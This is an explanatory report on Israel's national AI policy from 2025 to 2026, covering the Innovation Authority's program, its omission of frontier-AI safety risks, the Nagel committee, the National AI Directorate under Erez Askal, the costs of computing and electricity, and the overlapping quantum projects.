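The April 2025 program document has a section on safe and trustworthy AI that lists biased algorithms, attacks on AI systems, decisions that nobody can explain, deepfakes, disinformation and fraud, loss of privacy, breaches of intellectual property, unclear liability and danger to users. A separate chapter on jobs proposes retraining for people in "professions at risk".

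The document does not discuss people losing control of advanced AI, the use of AI to cause mass casualties, or the testing of frontier models before release. The omission is odd because the Israel Innovation Authority expects rapid progress. It describes generative AI as a significant stage on the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide variety of tasks much as a human can. It also expects AI agents to act in the physical and digital worlds. The document covers the benefits of these systems at length, but not what could go wrong if they acted against their operators' wishes.

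It also leaves out defence, which it says other bodies handle separately. This is a large exclusion in Israel, where the State Comptroller reported that AI was widely used during the war that began in October 2023, both in operations and in the search for hostages. The document describes the Program's plan to train about 100 AI experts a year for the defence system but does not say who checks the systems they build.

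### Israel's part in international AI safety work

In November 2023, Israel signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Ministry of Innovation published its policy the following month but deferred addressing frontier AI.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Israel's government nominated Ziv Katzir of the Innovation Authority to the report's expert advisory panel. Three months later, the Program's own document omitted these risks, which is hard to attribute to ignorance of the subject.

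The Israel Innovation Authority describes Israel as an active and influential participant in several international forums, including "the AI Safety Institutes", which are government bodies that test advanced models. Israel was not a founding member of the institutes' international network in November 2024, so the Authority may mean looser contacts with them.

In September 2024, Israel signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law when it opened for signature, alongside the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The treaty requires its members to assess and manage the risks of AI but gives them some freedom in how they do it. It excludes national security. The Ministry of Innovation led Israel's work on the treaty, and the Authority sat on the steering committee with the foreign and justice ministries and the National Digital Agency. Israel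 must ratify the treaty before it becomes binding, and had not done so by April 2025.

The stated aims of this diplomacy are partly defensive. Under the Program, Israel seeks to help shape international rules so that they remain compatible with its own and preserve its "freedom of action". Israel's influence may be limited. Knesset researchers recorded the criticism that the Program is too small to give Israel the standing in AI that it has in cybersecurity.

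### How far the Innovation Authority shapes the rules

The Authority, whose legal purposes are all economic, takes part in almost every stage of AI policy. The ministries consulted it on the 2023 paper, which proposed a steering committee of seven bodies, including the Authority, for the knowledge centre. The Authority also sits on the committee that oversees AI projects in the public sector.

The policy resembles what the Authority had asked for in its early reports, since the 2023 paper lists reducing regulatory barriers among the goals of responsible innovation.

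But the Authority cannot write AI rules, and it is only one of several members of these committees. The Ministry of Innovation chairs the centre's steering committee, and the Ministry of Justice helped to write the policy. Other officials were also favourable to industry. According to Legal 500, the Ministry of Justice issued an opinion in December 2022 that developers may generally train models on copyrighted works without permission. The leaders of the National Initiative had also made innovation central to their account of AI ethics. *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020), a report for the Council of Europe's AI committee, described an Israeli approach that tries to exploit AI's opportunities while addressing its challenges.

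The aim of growth therefore shapes Israel's policy on AI risk, partly through the Authority but probably more through the structure of government. The ministry that leads AI regulation exists to promote innovation and is also the Authority's parent ministry, so the ministry also influences the Authority. The Authority's own influence is clearest in the sandboxes, where it helps choose the fields and financial potential is a condition of entry.

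### The case for light rules, and the objections

Israel has more to lose than most countries from rules that drive technology companies away. High-tech contributes 18% of its GDP, nearly twice the share in the United States, according to the IAPP. Israeli companies sell mainly abroad, and the EU's AI Act applies to anyone who supplies the European market. A company that already follows the Act would gain little from a different Israeli law and would have to pay lawyers to comply with both. A small country is also unlikely to persuade large foreign developers to redesign their products for it.

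Another advantage of waiting is that a law written in 2021 would have missed most of the problems of generative AI. Banking and health regulators know their fields and can update their guidance quickly. The United Kingdom also chose sectoral regulation.

These arguments are good reasons to avoid a separate Israeli version of the EU's law, but less convincing as reasons to have few binding rules of any kind. A company can sell a carefully tested product in Europe and a less carefully tested one in Israel, and the EU's law does not protect Israelis from systems that only Israelis use. Matching the rules of "leading countries" is also difficult when those countries disagree. The EU has passed a detailed law, while the United States revoked its 2023 order on safe AI and replaced it with one that emphasises American leadership.

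The State Comptroller of Israel objected mainly to the policy's weak legal status. When the audit ended in 2024, the government had not approved the policy's principles, and the auditors warned that Israel was behind the EU and that the absence of regulation created risks. They advised the two ministries to update the principles in line with the Council of Europe treaty, submit them to the government for approval, and consider either a law like the EU's or binding rules for particular sectors.

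Arguably, the minister's endorsement already makes the policy official, and general law fills many of the gaps. The Ramat Gan ruling supports this view. But courts act only after someone has suffered harm and sued, and until then companies have to guess how the law applies. Legal 500 notes that Israeli law has no set formula for dividing liability between the developer of an AI system and the company that uses it. It advises employers who use AI in hiring to voluntarily follow standards like those of California or New York City. Under light regulation, these employers still have compliance work to do, and they also have to choose which rules to follow.

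A 2023 survey by the Privacy Protection Authority found that about 62% of the Israeli public were concerned about the use of AI in services they receive. If people avoid AI services because they don't trust them, weak protection could slow the growth the policy is meant to encourage.

For AI safety, the main weakness of sectoral regulation is that some dangers do not belong to any sector. If a general-purpose model can help someone make a biological weapon, neither the banking regulator nor the transport regulator is responsible for it. The best defense of the sectoral approach is that foreign companies build the most capable models, so an Israeli law on testing them would have little effect on their developers. But Israeli hospitals, ministries and utilities will use those models, and the government needs to know what they can do and how they fail. For that, it needs a team that can test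 models more than it needs a general AI law. The Program's list of tasks, which names a responsible body for everything from scholarships to school courses, does not assign model testing to anyone.

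## The move to the Prime Minister's Office, 2025 and 2026

The Program's slow progress became an argument for taking AI policy away from the bodies that ran the Program. In November 2024, the month the State Comptroller published the audit, officials circulated a proposal for a national AI council in the Prime Minister's Office. According to CTech's *Prime Minister's Office seeks control over public sector AI*, the council was to coordinate the government's AI work, and the proposal would have taken the new knowledge centre for regulators away from the Ministry of Innovation. Within a year the Prime Minister's Office had a larger body, the National AI Directorate (the Directorate).

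### The Nagel committee

In 2025 Netanyahu asked a committee to write a strategy for speeding up AI development and to propose a new agency under his office, according to JNS's *Netanyahu launches national AI strategy committee*. Yaakov Nagel, a former head of the National Security Council, chaired the committee. The other members included former army and intelligence officers and two professors of computer science. The Innovation Authority, the Ministry of Innovation and the Planning and Budgeting Committee had no seats and were only consulted, as Globes' *Draft national AI plan calls for spending NIS 25b* reported in July 2025. The committee had no economists, and the finance ministry had not worked out where the money would come from. People familiar with the committee's work told Globes that the members were supposed to think freely first and leave the orderly process for later.

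The draft called for NIS 25 billion over five years, roughly $7 billion, including NIS 8.5 billion for a 250-megawatt server farm. The final report kept the total but put NIS 18 billion of it into a state-owned supercomputer with about 60,000 GPUs by the end of 2029. Computing rose from about a third of the budget to nearly three quarters, unless the draft figure left out part of the cost. The committee also wanted NIS 2 billion to develop AI researchers and bring others back to Israel, NIS 1 billion for training in high schools and the army, a national language model, tax breaks, and looser privacy laws to open up more data. It raised the possibility of a civilian nuclear reactor to supply the electricity.

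The committee's members argued that the countries leading in AI would set the economic and geopolitical order, so leadership was an "existential necessity" for Israel. They put the cost at 0.25% of GDP, which is about right if the figure is annual, and expected the investment to pay for itself many times over. But their report contained no cost-benefit analysis to support that expectation, according to CTech's *60,000 GPUs and global talent*.

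The most detailed criticism came from Sobelman and Genkin (2025), in *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee*, a paper for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. They thought the committee was pursuing status symbols. One of its targets was for Israel to climb about ten places in the Oxford index, but Israel had already exceeded that target in the 2024 edition. Sobelman and Genkin attribute the rise to an error by the compilers, who mistook the ministries' December 2023 policy paper for a formally adopted national AI policy. If they are right, a government can improve its ranking by publishing a policy paper, even if nobody acts on it.

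They also questioned the supercomputer. Most of the committee's aims, such as better public services, depend on running finished models, which takes much less computing power than training new ones. Private companies also develop nearly all large models. Instead of one large facility, they proposed a research centre run by the universities, vouchers to cover any remaining academic need, a small government centre for sensitive data, and private data centres in Israel for industry. The committee had wanted state ownership to protect sensitive data and keep services running in a crisis, but a small government centre could do much of that. Sobelman and Genkin acknowledged that their own institute had earlier recommended a supercomputer with at least 40,000 processors.

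### The Directorate and its head

In late September 2025 the government adopted Resolution 3375, which created the Directorate. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective* notes that most OECD countries already had such a body. The Directorate received 20 staff positions and NIS 120 million for 2025 and 2026, less than half a percent of what Nagel's committee had asked for. From 2027 it was to have NIS 13 million a year for salaries and running costs. According to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government* (2025), the government also promised to approve a multi-year national plan within 120 days, or by late January 2026.

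The Prime Minister's Office said it had taken charge because AI would affect the economy, society, national security and Israel's international standing. The finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, said that whoever led the field today would "dictate the rules in the world of tomorrow". A better reason is that, according to the State Comptroller's audit, nobody had overall responsibility for a national program. A prime minister can put more pressure on a slow ministry than a voluntary forum can. But the government added the Prime Minister's Office as a coordinator without replacing the TELEM Forum, which still needed coordinating.

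Officials suggested another motive to CTech. The Prime Minister's Office, rather than the innovation minister, Gila Gamliel, would control the new budget, and the Directorate would have easier rules for hiring and contracting. CTech's *Netanyahu’s office takes direct control of Israel’s AI policy* also reported that the decision overturned Resolution 212, under which the innovation minister led policy on AI regulation and data. The Prime Minister's Office described the Directorate's powers more narrowly in The Jerusalem Post, saying it would give ministries "professional guidance and consultation" on regulation. This suggests that the ministries would still make the rules.

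On 12 October 2025 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, would head the Directorate. Askal had commanded Unit 9900, which handles visual intelligence, and had led the army's digital transformation. The office appointed him without a tender. The Civil Service Commission defended the exemption by saying the work was urgent and the job was a security position, and limited it to the first appointment. CTech's reporter thought that Askal might well be the best candidate but that an open competition would have taken only a few weeks. The government then approved the national plan almost five months after its own deadline, which makes the urgency argument look weak. Globes later reported that Askal was seen as inexperienced in civilian affairs and had never worked in high-tech.

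Globes reported in August 2026 that two of the Program's leading figures had resigned, but gave no reasons. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford professor and a founder of the Israeli AI company AI21, had chaired the Program's scientific advisory committee. Ziv Katzir had headed the TELEM Forum, according to Globes, and was the Authority official Israel nominated to the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report.

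### The decisions of 2026

On 17 May 2026 the government approved a preliminary work plan for the Directorate, covering academic talent, centres to develop AI applications, and computing power for universities and the public sector. According to JNS's *Israel launches AI strategy centered on talent, computing power and fast-track incubators*, the state would make 5,000 of the most advanced GPUs accessible each year from 2027 to 2032. This could mean 5,000 new GPUs each year, for a total of 30,000, or access to 5,000 at any one time. Even 5,000 would be five times the state's quota at the Nebius data centre.

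The Directorate's full national plan followed on 16 June. Israel National News listed eight main provisions. The government set a goal of 100,000 processors for Israel and called for a national quantum computer, based on Israeli technology as far as possible. It would set up a mechanism for long-term policy on changes in the labour market and concentrate on cybersecurity, deepfakes and "physical AI" (robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world). The other provisions covered international alliances, training, better public services and a national AI institute.

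Netanyahu launched the plan on 9 August, with an election approaching. He said its goals were to make Israel a "global superpower" in AI and to promote its economic success (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel launches national AI program, Benjamin Netanyahu vows to become global superpower*). Three days later Askal presented the details, which Globes called "extremely modest". Pupils in the eighth and ninth grades would get 30 hours of AI lessons a year. The Directorate would bring 100 scientists back to Israel, of whom three had agreed so far. It had also published a statement of intent for a "physical AI city" with its own hospital and school. The plan had no itemised budget. At the launch, Askal had called the plan only a first step.

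### Two ideas of a national institute

The institute opened on 9 November 2026 as the National Institute for Impact Oriented AI, part of the Directorate. It will work on nine national challenges, including health care, ageing, education and the climate, according to i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026). It will choose 10 to 14 projects each year and aims to have five of the first ten in use within a year. Askal's examples were fourth-grade mathematics, traffic jams on Highway 6 and a patient's first meeting with a doctor. For each problem, the staff will identify the main obstacle, which may be regulation, data, technology or the way people work. They will then develop a solution and hand it to an organisation that can run it permanently.

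In April 2025 the Israel Innovation Authority had set out the Program's plan for a different institute, an independent one for basic research. The Program's managers saw basic research as a way to keep Israel's scientific advantage and train future professors. A basic research institute might produce no useful results for a decade, but the new institute should produce some within a year. Its leaders want the public to judge it by measurable effects on daily life, which is a better test than most of the Program's own targets.

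But the new institute doesn't replace the old proposal. A hospital may well find that its obstacle is a badly organised appointment system, which can be fixed without new science. Israel's shortage of AI researchers will remain, and the institute's projects will compete for the same people. The institute is also less independent, since it belongs to the Prime Minister's Office. If its staff conclude that a regulation is holding up their own project, they will be advising the government to relax it.

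### The price of 100,000 processors

In August 2026 Globes put the price of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors at $135,000 each. The table multiplies that price by each number of processors under discussion, and excludes the cost of buildings and electricity.

| Proposal | Processors | Cost at $135,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel committee, 2025 | 60,000 by the end of 2029 | $8.1 billion |
| Decision of 17 May 2026, if all are new | 5,000 a year for six years | $675 million a year |
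| Decision of 16 June 2026 | 100,000 | $13.5 billion |
| Compromise under discussion, August 2026 | 3,000 to 6,000 bought by the state | $405 million to $810 million |

At three shekels to the dollar, $13.5 billion would be about NIS 40 billion, well above the Nagel committee's budget for its entire plan. The committee's estimate for the supercomputer also looks too low at this price. It comes to NIS 300,000 per GPU, or less than $90,000 at the 2025 rate, and was meant to cover construction and maintenance too.

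The size of the Directorate's budget is unclear. Globes gives its 2026 budget as NIS 3 billion, while The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns* still mentioned only the original NIS 120 million in November. Globes also reports that the Directorate expected NIS 2.5 billion for processors, on top of NIS 1.1 billion that the government had approved for the Planning and Budgeting Committee and then moved into the Directorate's budget. The finance ministry refused to combine the two into NIS 3.6 billion and allowed an increase of only NIS 1 billion. These figures do not obviously add up to NIS 3 billion, and the Directorate did not say at the August presentation how it would divide the money.

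The finance ministry is divided. Its Accountant General helps the Directorate with purchasing, while its Budget Department considers the plan bombastic. According to Globes, officials on both sides of the purchase were willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 processors for the government and universities, and to encourage private companies to buy tens of thousands more for industry. This is close to what Sobelman and Genkin had recommended. It also fits the Directorate's role as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* described it in June, which was to coordinate private projects and reduce bureaucracy more than build infrastructure itself.

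The government's goal of 100,000 processors is much less demanding than it appears, because it does not specify who has to buy them. Nvidia and its partners already plan to install twice as many in Israel by 2030. If they succeed, Israel will exceed the goal with little public spending.

### Electricity and a site abroad

In the summer of 2026 the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for private data centres during a four-month review. Globes reported that this had frozen dozens of planned server farms. Customers began to renegotiate their contracts, and the American cloud company CoreWeave decided not to enter the Israeli market. Shares in Mega Or, a data centre developer, fell 22% in a month.

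The Directorate replied only to this criticism in the Globes article. It said it was getting involved and was confident that Israel could supply 2 gigawatts, enough for most of the demand. It was drafting new approval criteria with the finance ministry and the regulator. Developers might have to prove, for example, that they can finance a large data centre or that they have good enough relations with Nvidia to obtain its newest processors. Such criteria would stop speculative projects from reserving capacity but would also favour large companies. People in the industry complained that the Directorate had reacted to the crisis when it should have treated electricity as a central task from the start.

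Two gigawatts would be more than enough for the national target of 100,000 processors. If each processor needs 4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the target would require 400 megawatts, a fifth of that capacity. Askal presented the same 2 gigawatts as a goal in November, so the capacity had yet to be built.

Globes reported that officials were planning to put the government's own supercomputer in another country, though people in the Prime Minister's Office were still arguing about this. Supporters say that construction would be much faster abroad. Critics object that a foreign government would then have power over an essential resource, and the objection is hard to answer because independence is the Directorate's main reason for wanting the machine. A partial answer is to train models abroad but run the ones that essential services rely on in Israel. If the host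 country then cut off access, research would stop, but hospitals and power stations could carry on.

### What the Innovation Authority keeps

The Program continued after the Directorate arrived, and its second phase runs until 2027. The Authority still allocates the state's share of the Nebius machine, funds the data repositories and gives grants to AI companies. Some of the work is now joint. For example, the Directorate helps to sponsor the newer scheme for recruiting experts from abroad. In other areas the responsibilities are unclear. The Budget Department was especially sceptical about the arrangements for buying processors, because both the TELEM Forum's members and the Directorate now have a say.

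Quantum computing is the clearest case of overlap. A quantum computer uses the behaviour of very small physical systems to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer impractically long. The Innovation Authority had for years been running a NIS 1.1 billion national quantum plan, and the government had decided that the Authority would lead quantum policy, with the aim of adding NIS 1.25 billion over the next five years. The Authority invited proposals for an Israeli quantum computer by 2029, with NIS 100 million for 2026 alone.

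On 4 August 2026 the Directorate and the Accountant General announced their own tender, Project Nexus, for a national quantum computing platform, the news site ynet reported. They published no budget for it. According to Globes, the Directorate wants a machine that researchers can use through the cloud and that does not depend on a single technology, such as trapped ions or superconducting circuits.

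The two projects could complement each other if the Authority paid for developing the hardware and the Directorate paid for access to it. Globes' anonymous sources saw no sign of such a plan. They said that suppliers did not know which body was in charge and that the confusion was embarrassing potential foreign partners. Ten months earlier, when the Directorate's head was appointed in October 2025, The Jerusalem Post had asked whether the Directorate's work on supercomputing would include quantum computers. The Prime Minister's Office did not reply in time for publication.

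The Directorate also asked companies for information on national options for foundation models. Globes describes this as a call for proposals, but ynet calls it a preliminary request, which fits better with Globes' own report that the Directorate had not decided whether to build an Israeli model. The aim is to protect Israeli institutions in case a foreign company or government cuts off their access to models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

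### The Directorate on regulation and safe AI

When the Nagel committee was preparing its report, Israeli companies hoped it would bring some order to AI regulation. Globes reported that the Privacy Protection Authority, the cyber directorate and the Ministry of Justice were drafting rules without coordination, and that some of these rules contradicted each other. The government then tasked the Directorate with promoting policy on regulation and ethics. In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post described the Directorate's aim as rules that create order without stifling innovation, which is close to the existing policy of responsible innovation.

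Askal went further in November, according to the news site Arutz Sheva. He called for trustworthy AI systems, clear responsibility for how they work and what they produce, and a public debate on values and ethics. He wanted flexible regulation that could keep up with the technology. He also said that Israel must protect AI systems against attack and misuse. The Directorate can draw on the country's strength in cybersecurity for this.

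So far the Directorate has done much less about regulation than about infrastructure. None of the eight provisions that Israel National News listed in June deals with general AI regulation or model testing, although work on deepfakes addresses one specific danger. The details Askal presented in August concerned lessons, scientists, processors and quantum computing. Guidance may also prove hard to turn into binding rules. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that the cyber directorate, a similar body with far more staff, had failed for over a decade to get the Knesset to put its powers into law.

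Askal talks most about the danger of depending on foreign companies. He warned in November that AI would soon run electricity, water and health care, and that countries without a plan could lose much of their sovereignty to these companies within five to seven years. An Israeli model on Israeli computers would reduce that risk, but a hospital could still be worse off using it if it made more mistakes than a foreign model.

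### After the election

The plan's future now depends on a new government. Before the election, Netanyahu's party, Likud, announced that Oren Dobronsky, an entrepreneur and television personality who was 11th on its list, would be responsible for AI if the party stayed in power. Coalition talks were still under way on 9 November, the day the institute opened, according to the news site NEWSru.co.il. Askal's staff had hoped for about NIS 5 billion after the election, but Globes saw no guarantee that the Directorate would survive in its present form. A cabinet decision created the Directorate, so the next cabinet can change or abolish it by another decision. The Innovation Authority has more protection because it is based on a law that only the Knesset can repeal.
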